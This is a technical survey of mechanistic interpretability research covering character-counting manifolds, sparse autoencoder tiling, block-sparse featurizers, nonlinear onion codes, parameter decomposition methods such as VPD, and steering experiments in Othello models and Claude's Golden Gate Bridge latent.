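*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to predict where lines break. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

The model stores the number of characters so far along the curve through six dimensions described earlier. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in that number, so even such a high score doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

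The extra dimensions help the model compare the count $c$ with the line width $k$. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product, after applying a linear map to each. Imagine a simplified version in which the model stores both numbers as angles, at $\omega$ degrees per character. A head that also rotates one of the vectors by $\varphi$ degrees gets the score

$$\cos\big(\omega(k-c)-\varphi\big),$$

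which is highest when the line has $\varphi/\omega$ characters left. With $\omega = 2$ and $\varphi = 20$, the head responds most strongly ten characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. This is impossible if the model stores each number as a length along a line. The dot product is then a multiple of $ck$, which has no peak as the end approaches.

Some attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku twist the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width at a fixed offset. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several with different offsets can. The model must then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

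Removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another also changed where the model broke a line. In records of code changes, where "@@" is a separator, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. The researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose as a kind of optical illusion, and this disrupted the model's prediction of the line break, as they had expected.

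The researchers first tried to understand the task with probes and activation swaps, but made little progress because they were testing for the wrong quantities. A learned dictionary led them to the right ones. They consider the dictionary's description true but needlessly complicated, because it breaks one curve into many latents and interactions.

### How a dictionary of directions covers a curve

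Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways for an SAE to represent a curve. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the curve. All of them fire for every value of the feature, and their relative strengths give the position on the curve. In *tiling*, each latent fires on only part of the curve. They call tiling *shattering* when the parts barely overlap, and *dilution* when many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

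Capture, shattering and dilution can each mislead someone who inspects latents one at a time. With capture, one latent fires on all seven days of the week. The label "days of the week" is correct, but it leaves out what the differences in activation strength mean. With shattering, a latent for Wednesday may pass every test of its label, and the person inspecting it has no reason to suspect that it belongs to the same feature as the latent for Thursday. With dilution, a latent may cover an arbitrary stretch of the curve, so even a careful label can make little sense.

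The original sparsity penalty favours tiling for the same reason that it favours merged units. To see which pattern SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues first trained them on synthetic sums of circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes. SAEs with about four active latents came closest to capture. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The researchers then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents were needed to rebuild known curves, such as those for colours and temperatures. The reconstructions kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions the curves occupy, which indicates dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" would be accurate but would not show that the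 latent helps to locate a year on a curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports the same difficulty with character counts, where automatic labels often miss a latent's role in the counting.

The next problem is finding which latents belong together. Latents that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions, so grouping them by similarity of direction may not work. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, a tool from physics, to estimate which pairs of latents fire together or exclude each other more than expected, given how often each fires and the activity of the other latents in the dictionary. In a small test with nine latents from three features, this separated the features clearly, while similarity of direction did not. The weakness of grouping by direction could be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few circles. Using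 the Ising model, Bhalla and colleagues also found a previously unknown curve related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains some of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds, because a curve can have many equally good tilings. In the counting task, however, dictionaries of different sizes divided the range of counts in much the same way. The researchers who studied that task suspect that the start of the line acts as an anchor, which a circle doesn't have.

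### Dictionaries made of blocks

If features can have several dimensions, a dictionary could have entries with several dimensions as well. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such a dictionary a *block-sparse featurizer*. Each entry is a block of $b$ directions, and the aim is to minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert x-\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of blocks with } z_g \neq 0).$$

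The columns of $D_g$ are the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ is a vector of $b$ coordinates. The penalty depends only on how many blocks are active, so using all the coordinates within an active block doesn't increase it. Minimising the objective exactly is impractical. The simplest version computes the coordinates with a linear encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks where $z_g$ has the largest norm. It has no ReLU because representing a full circle requires negative coordinates as well as positive ones. The norm of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the direction of $z_g$ indicates the feature's value.

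Fel and colleagues tested three versions on synthetic sums of known shapes. The block that best matched each shape explained between 93% and 97% of the variance in that shape's contribution, close to the ceiling of 99%. A TopK SAE explained 53%, even though it could use as many of its best latents as a block has directions. The SAE scored low because it spreads each shape over many latents, so its full reconstruction may still contain the information. Because the synthetic data fit the assumptions behind blocks exactly, the test shows that the method works if activations are sums of such shapes, but not whether real activations have that structure.

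Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe real activations to a given accuracy. Some of those bits are used to list which entries are active. If a dictionary has 10,000 blocks of three directions and ten blocks are active, the list takes $\log_2\binom{10000}{10}$, or about 111 bits. An SAE with the same 30,000 directions, 30 of them active, needs about 338 bits for its list. But larger blocks need more bits for coordinates, because each active block has more of them. In DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

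We can't conclude from that average that most of the model's features are curved, because a block could also hold several ordinary directions that tend to be active together. The reducibility tests by Engels and colleagues could be used to distinguish the two cases.

The curve detectors of Inception v1 are a better-understood case. Each of these neurons can be interpreted on its own as responding to curves in a narrow range of angles, and SAE latents had filled some of the gaps between them. A single block covered all the angles, and each neuron responded to part of this one variable. Most of the block's variation followed a pattern that repeats every 360 degrees, but 18% followed one that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains an old observation that some curve neurons respond to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

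*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that dictionaries made of blocks still split features. It proposes a new rule for selecting blocks that reduces the splitting, and also proposes blocks of different sizes. Most of the evidence so far is from image models, although *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison with SAEs to models that control robots. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun expect that other kinds of model will need other designs.

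### Does a circle contradict the linear account?

Two linear probes, one for each coordinate, can read a position on a circle. The linear representation hypothesis, as Olah restated it for Anthropic, allows for this, and Olah argued that multidimensional features would require few changes to existing methods. Someone interested only in Tuesday can still look for a Tuesday direction, and adding that direction to the activations still makes sense.

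The evidence on weekdays mostly supports this reply. In GPT-2, the weekday points vary most in how strongly the feature is present, and the circle gets wider as that strength increases. The points therefore form something like a cone, as they should if length represents intensity. Mistral's reliance on the angle also fits this reply.

Addition is less straightforward within a single feature. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to one that points exactly at Tuesday and is 1.25 times as long as either. Features can still combine by vector addition when they are as different as a weekday and a colour, but two weekdays at the same token would be mistaken for a third. This causes no trouble if a token only ever has one day to represent. Still, the seven directions aren't independent, so it is wrong to count them as seven features, even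 though a probe for each day works. The linear account can be kept if it treats the whole circle as one feature.

### Codes that no subspace separates

In a real counterexample, length would represent something other than strength. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports one in small recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and keep all their memory in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order.

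The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred in the sequence. They marked its position by scale. In simplified form, the memory of the sequence "c, a, b" might be

$$h = e_c + 0.1\,e_a + 0.01\,e_b,$$

where $e_a$ is the direction for token "a". The network outputs the dominant token, "c", receives it back as input, and subtracts its contribution. Now "a" dominates, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, because the network reaches each token by peeling off the one before it.

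A short argument shows why a linear probe can't read the second token. Take sequences of two tokens and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be a probe's dot products with $e_a$ and $e_b$. A probe for "b is second" must give "a, b" a higher score than "a, a", which requires $w_b > w_a$. It must also give "a, b" a higher score than "b, a", so that

$$w_a + 0.1\,w_b > w_b + 0.1\,w_a,$$

which requires $w_a > w_b$. No probe can satisfy both conditions, although the memory contains the answer.

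Csordás and colleagues tested for ordinary linear codes by searching for a separate subspace for each position and swapping its contents between sequences. The swaps never worked in the two smallest networks, and swapping subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked only 1% of the time. Subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled for that position, worked 83% and 87% of the time. A nonlinear probe that read the whole sequence at once also failed, but one that removed tokens one at a time was almost perfect.

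Larger networks did use separate subspaces, and linear swaps succeeded 91% of the time at 512 dimensions and 100% at 1,024. Edits based on scale also worked on these networks about 95% of the time, so the success of such edits doesn't by itself prove that a network uses an onion code. But the failure of the linear swaps in the small networks refutes the claim that neural networks always represent features as directions or subspaces.

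It is much weaker evidence about language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, because a large model also has to fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test any transformers. A transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because attention gives it direct access to earlier tokens. If it does so anyway, a linear probe could miss information that the model later uses, and an auditor would have to guess the form of the code before reading it.

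## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Decomposing activations requires guessing how the network encodes things, whether as directions, circles or onion codes. The weights contain the operations that work on those codes, so decomposing the weights might require fewer guesses. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that any combination of the resulting pieces is still a set of weights for the original network, whereas a transcoder is a separate imitation.

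### Three requirements

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) introduced the three requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights, that few are necessary on any one input, and that each is simple. Without the last requirement, a decomposition could consist of a single piece, the whole network. The simplest possible piece is a matrix of rank one, which reads one direction and writes one direction.

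The 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is small enough to split by hand. One can split it along the axes,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

or along the diagonals,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

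In both splits, the pieces sum exactly to the original matrix, and every piece has rank one. Suppose each input lies on one of the two diagonals, such as $(3,3)$ or $(2,-2)$. Given $(3,3)$, one diagonal piece returns $(3,3)$ and the other returns zero, so deleting the second doesn't change the output. The axis pieces return $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and both are necessary. The diagonal split therefore needs only one piece per input, while the axis split needs two. If the inputs lay on the axes instead, the axis split would be better, even though the matrix would be the same. So the choice of split depends on the data the network processes, not on the weights alone.

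### From gradients to random removal

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), made each piece a set of weights for the whole network, so one piece could span several layers. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each piece affected the output. It then added up the most influential pieces and trained their sum to match the original network's output. A penalty kept the rank of each piece low.

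APD recovered the intended pieces, with a small error, in three toy networks. For one of them, the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, the intended pieces may not have been the right answer, because the network's low loss came from cancelling leaks.

APD was impractical for language models because every piece took as much memory as the whole network. Its gradient estimates of each piece's importance were also unreliable, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be close to zero even when removing the piece entirely would have a large effect.

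Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) addressed both problems in June 2025. It splits the network into *subcomponents*, rank-one matrices that each belong to a single weight matrix. For the language model described below, 38,912 subcomponents take about 121 million numbers, while the same number of complete sets of weights would take about 1.1 trillion.

SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with a second network, which predicts how necessary each subcomponent is on the current input. This prediction, the *causal importance* $g_c$, lies between 0 and 1. Training tests it by weakening the subcomponents and checking the output. Subcomponent $c$ runs at strength

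$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0\le r_c\le 1,$$

and the weight matrix becomes $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^{\top}$, with $V_c$ the direction read and $U_c$ the direction written, as before. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If $g_c$ is 0, it may have any strength from nothing to full. SPD picks each $r_c$ at random and trains the altered network to reproduce the original output.

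### Why every combination matters

Deleting all the unneeded pieces at once and checking the output is not enough, as an example with the identity matrix shows. Suppose the inputs point in 100 directions $u_1,\dots,u_{100}$ of length one, spaced evenly over half a circle, and each direction has a piece $u_k u_k^{\top}$. These pieces sum to 50 times the identity, so a leftover of −49 times the identity is added to correct the total. Given an input along $u_k$, piece $k$ alone returns the right output.

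This decomposition is just a lookup table of the inputs, although it seems to need only one piece per input. The output is right when everything except piece $k$ is deleted and when nothing is deleted, but it is 50 times too long when only the leftover is deleted. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require a decomposition to work when the unneeded pieces are removed in any combination. This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for one text and another set accounts for a second text, the two sets together should work on both.

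Random removal exposes a lookup table like this one, but it can miss many small errors that add up when particular pieces are removed together. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each change some score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. If each piece is kept at a random strength, the changes mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.03. Deleting only the 50 pieces that lower the score gives an error of 0.5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random removal alone, they could find combinations of removals that made the output worse than random.

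Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a search for the worst combination. The search adjusts the $r_c$ step by step to make the output as wrong as possible, and training adjusts the subcomponents to withstand it. With the settings for their language model, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}+10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}+10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

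- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ measure how far the output moves under the worst removals found and under random ones. The measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ adds up $g_c^p$ over all subcomponents, so that few count as necessary. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count.
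- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. Any remaining difference counts as unneeded on every input, so the search can remove that too.

The loss includes a frequency term because a rank-one matrix can still do two jobs. Suppose a subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each on 500 tokens. Splitting it in two leaves the total number of uses at 1,000, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ does not favor the split. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ multiplies each use by the logarithm of one plus the subcomponent's total uses in the batch. That gives $1000\log_2 1001\approx 9{,}967$ for the shared subcomponent and $1000\log_2 501\approx 8{,}969$ for the pair, so splitting lowers the penalty.

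In VPD, a transformer predicts causal importance. It reads the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the text, including later positions, and outputs one number per subcomponent per position.

An unlimited search would be too strict. If a network computes in superposition, its inactive circuits all add a little noise, and a search could rule out every short explanation by keeping only the noise that pushes in one direction. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same removals across a whole batch of texts, so it is more likely to find systematic flaws than accidents of one text. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

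### A model with 67 million parameters

The researchers tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a broad collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, 9,972 subcomponents were still alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. Processing a typical token required 205 of them, a count that Linsefors uses in her argument about neurons.

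The table shows how well the model predicts text when different sets of subcomponents run. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that had been used when it reached the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
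| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the model is therefore recognisable but noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues' SAE scored a similar 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different to compare closely.

The adversarial results are less encouraging, because they show that some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents do matter. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160-step search made the model's output much worse than uniform guessing.

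Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active units, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting units. But VPD is trained on the model's output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's activations. When they trained transcoders on the output too, the best ones did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for. With 16 active latents per layer, one kind of transcoder increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

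That advantage depended on the test conditions. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. This is good evidence that VPD imitates the original computation more closely, even where it predicts text less well.

VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. In the test, a language model was given several passages that activated a unit and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD did well only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This cutoff seems reasonable, since it raised the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. Larger dictionaries did not cause feature splitting. With eight times the capacity, the number of live subcomponents stayed between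 6,500 and 7,000.

### Attention across several heads

Unlike the transcoder analyses that hold attention patterns fixed, VPD splits the matrices that produce those patterns. A *query* matrix acts on the position that is looking back, and a *key* matrix on the position it might look at. Leaving out the adjustment for distance, the score that a head gives to looking from position $t$ to position $s$ is

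$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot x_t)\,(U_c\cdot U_{c'})\,(V_{c'}\cdot x_s),$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. Researchers can therefore work out how much each pair contributes.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are necessary on nearly every token, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. The pair does this in several heads at once, whereas an older analysis would assign the job to a single "previous-token head". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

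Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems". It pairs with a key subcomponent for "it", and together they detect phrases like "it is". The query subcomponent also responds strongly to the verb in "he was", but it is usually unnecessary there because no matching key is present. The pair sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

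### Six subcomponents or 150

For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. Six were enough when they tested only removing all the others at once, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

The six subcomponents form two clear pathways. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position through the last layer's attention. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that might follow it. Removing one attention subcomponent on the first pathway from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The six also gave the right pronoun for "The lady lost her crown".

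Subcomponents outside these six also affect the prediction. When the researchers searched for the worst way to remove the others, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They needed a set of 150 subcomponents to withstand such a search, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. Many of the extra subcomponents probably suppress other predictions, which would explain why the six scored higher than the full model.

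Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects a large fraction of published work that finds small subnetworks by masking the rest of a model. Such a subnetwork may be sufficient when everything else is off, or at its average, without fully accounting for the computation. They didn't run their search on other groups' subnetworks, so their claim is a prediction. The search would be worth running on the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, since that circuit passed with every other neuron at its average. If the circuit failed this time, the earlier result would still hold, but the failure would show that the other neurons matter more than the averages suggest.

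The larger set for "her" is also only partly understood. The researchers traced its strongest connections on this sentence. These connections show how much one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them.

### Editing through components

If subcomponents are real units, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the opening character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on ordinary colons. They replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of "o", to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

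The manual edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds small trained matrices to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the manual edit near the emoticons but more in other text. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers say they chose the task because the model had subcomponents that suited it.

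In a later exploratory experiment, Goodfire used the same model and decomposition to try to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training could change only the strengths of 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. This worked better than LoRA when there was little German training text, but it usually also damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian. Most of the 16 subcomponents were labeled as relating to foreign text in general, and only one was labeled as relating only to German.

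The next version trained a single number, the strength of that subcomponent. The best solution reversed its sign. About four tokens of German text were enough to reduce the model's German predictions to the level of random guessing, with almost no loss in English. LoRA needed 32 tokens for a comparable result. The edit also left French and Spanish almost untouched, although nothing in the training was designed to protect them. LoRA damaged both, even when restricted to the weight matrix that contains the German subcomponent.

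The model still got worse at Italian, and the texts that activate the subcomponent showed that it responds to Italian too. The side effect therefore came from a wrong label. This is promising evidence that components can help control what fine-tuning changes. But the comparison gives the subcomponent an advantage, because the decomposition had already used a large amount of German text. A LoRA trained to protect French and Spanish might also have spared them, and the experiment didn't include SAEs or steering vectors.

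### Larger models, tuning and cost

All the results so far come from a very small model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. In the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 20%, VPD's subcomponents scored 37% in GPT-2 small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B. Removing the subcomponents that most affected a chosen SAE latent was no more precise than removing random ones.

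Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method, which scored between 57% and 68% on the same test and made much more precise edits. Their method learns activation features and weight components together, so that each component is active exactly when its feature is. It trains on the matrix's own output rather than the model's final output. They argue that this local signal matters in deep models, where many layers separate the two.

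The comparison isn't entirely fair to VPD. Cao and colleagues judged edits by their effect on SAE latents, which suits a method that learns similar features. They also used the same VPD loss settings for all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues say a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, three of them extensively. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active. However, Cao and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they let the sparsity penalty adjust automatically.

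The rival method also gives up much of the original proposal, since its loss doesn't require the components to add up to the weights or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements and got mixed or worse results. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so their success is little evidence about whether VPD's criteria can work in large models. The method also brings back the problem of choosing a dictionary for the activations.

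The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The network that predicts causal importance for the 67-million-parameter model has about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model, not counting the adversarial search. Better engineering would reduce this, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text. That would take less computation but could miss whatever the model does on other text.

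### Grouping the pieces, and whether there is one answer

APD's pieces could span the whole network, but VPD's subcomponents each belong to one matrix. A mechanism that uses several matrices, or several directions in one matrix, therefore comes out in parts that someone has to put back together. Bushnaq and colleagues do this after training by choosing groups that minimise

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

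where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is necessary, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. Fewer groups make it cheaper to say which ones a token uses, but larger groups are more complicated to describe. The researcher sets the balance with $\alpha$. With 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents that are necessary together 90% of the time should merge if $\alpha$ is below about 60. If they coincide half the time, they should merge only if it is below about 6.6.

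The grouping depends on a number that Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. It also considers only subcomponents that are necessary at the same position in the text, so it can miss attention mechanisms whose query and key parts act on different words. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis because the subcomponents were usually interpretable alone. Individual subcomponents are enough for editing emoticons, but the larger aim of finding whole mechanisms remains mostly untested.

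The three requirements also do not always select a single decomposition. In the identity example, suppose half the inputs are spread evenly over the two axes and half over the two diagonals. The axis split and the diagonal split then both need an average of 1.5 pieces per input, and their pieces are equally simple and equally common. Real data will rarely produce an exact tie, but near-ties could be common in a large network.

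Different training runs of VPD gave different results. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run, the average similarity was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on the network's output were about as inconsistent between runs, but standard ones, which match each layer's activations, reached 0.81. The researchers suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, agreement between runs is the wrong test, and the case for any one decomposition depends on whether its unneeded pieces can really be removed. At present, a long enough search can still find combinations of those pieces that can't be removed.

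## Steering experiments that test whether concepts are directions

If a network represents a concept as a direction, adding that direction should make the network behave as if the concept were present, and should change nothing else. This is a stricter test than reading the concept with a probe. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that a probe can pick up information the model never uses. An edit that changes the output must have acted on something that affects the computation, but it is hard to determine what that was.

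### The board inside an Othello network

The most precise test of this kind used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", with no description of the board. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A copy trained only on games that avoided one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary games, so memorised games can't explain the result.

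The legal moves depend on the position, so Li and colleagues tried to read the position from the activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The network seemed to use the board position without representing it linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than its colour. With these labels, linear probes on the later layers were right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. Recognising the empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc would give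 roughly the lower figure. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same effect of relabelling and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the network.

A little algebra explains the failure. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when $m\,t = 1$. If $m$ and $t$ each have their own direction, a linear probe can compute only

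$$a\,m + b\,t + c.$$

To detect black discs, the linear probe's score must be positive for $(m,t) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and negative for $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The two scores in each pair add up to $2c$, so $2c$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at every layer. Editing one layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers bring in unedited information from earlier moves. They compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The average was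 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.10 with the added vector. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which adjusts activations with gradient descent, did about the same, with 0.12 errors. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

This test is especially good because the rules of Othello specify exactly which moves should become legal or illegal, so any side effects on other squares would have shown up as errors. The result also supports the idea that features combine by addition, since the activation holds the state of 64 squares at once and the edit changed one of them. But the network had plenty of room for these features. Each square's three states take two directions, so the whole board needs at most 128 of the 512 dimensions. A language model presumably has to pack its features more tightly.

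Even here, the board directions are only part of the explanation. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network also has simpler rules for positions with few empty squares. Yet editing the board in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so an edit can succeed even where the network has another way of getting the answer.

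### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known steering result in a large model used an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the latent at ten times its highest normal activation and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than giving its usual answer that it was an AI and didn't have one. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model steered this way, and it brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

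Nobody specified which concepts the SAE should find, so it is impressive that the direction's effect matched the texts that activate it. It is less clear whether the model behaved as the hypothesis predicts, because there is no rule for what a model should say when the concept of a bridge is ten times stronger than any text makes it. The label suggests that the model would talk more about the bridge, which it did, but it also claimed to be the bridge, which is a different and rather surprising effect. The demonstration supports the claim that some directions have recognisable meanings over some range, but it provides little evidence about whether length represents intensity.

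### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments of November 2026 test the two tenets of the linear hypothesis more directly. If a vector's length represents intensity, adding one vector at four strengths should produce four degrees of the same behaviour. But Hewitt trained a vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_4$ so that adding $\alpha_i v$ steers a common language model towards task $i$ and none of the others. One task was negative sentiment, as judged by another language model, and the corner-shop prompt described earlier belongs to it.

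In the second experiment, $v_1$ steers the model towards one task and $v_2$ towards another. If features combine by addition, $v_1 + v_2$ should produce both behaviours, but it produced a third, unrelated behaviour.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent on a likelihood with a KL penalty. In an objective of this type, the likelihood term rewards the steered model for giving high probability to example responses that show the desired behaviour. The KL penalty limits how far the model's output distribution moves, which helps keep the text coherent. Neither term measures how the unsteered model represents the behaviour.

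It may seem odd that length alone could select a behaviour, but a few ordinary neurons are enough. Suppose three of them read the strength $\alpha$ along one direction, and together they contribute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-3).$$

This is zero up to $\alpha = 1$, rises to 1 at $\alpha = 2$, and is zero again from $\alpha = 3$ onwards. Four such groups with different thresholds would respond to four different strengths. A neuron whose threshold is crossed only when $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both present could start a third behaviour and suppress the first two. Hewitt's vectors may work in some other way, but later layers contain many nonlinear units that an optimiser could use to produce such effects.

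### Are trained vectors natural?

One objection is that the model never uses these vectors itself. The linear hypothesis is about the vectors a network uses to represent its features, and an optimiser that searches the whole space may find a vector that has a strange effect but isn't one of these. A difference of means is at least computed from activations that the model produced on real text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the difference of means as a method that needs no optimisation, and contrasts it with objectives that maximise the likelihood of the steered response.

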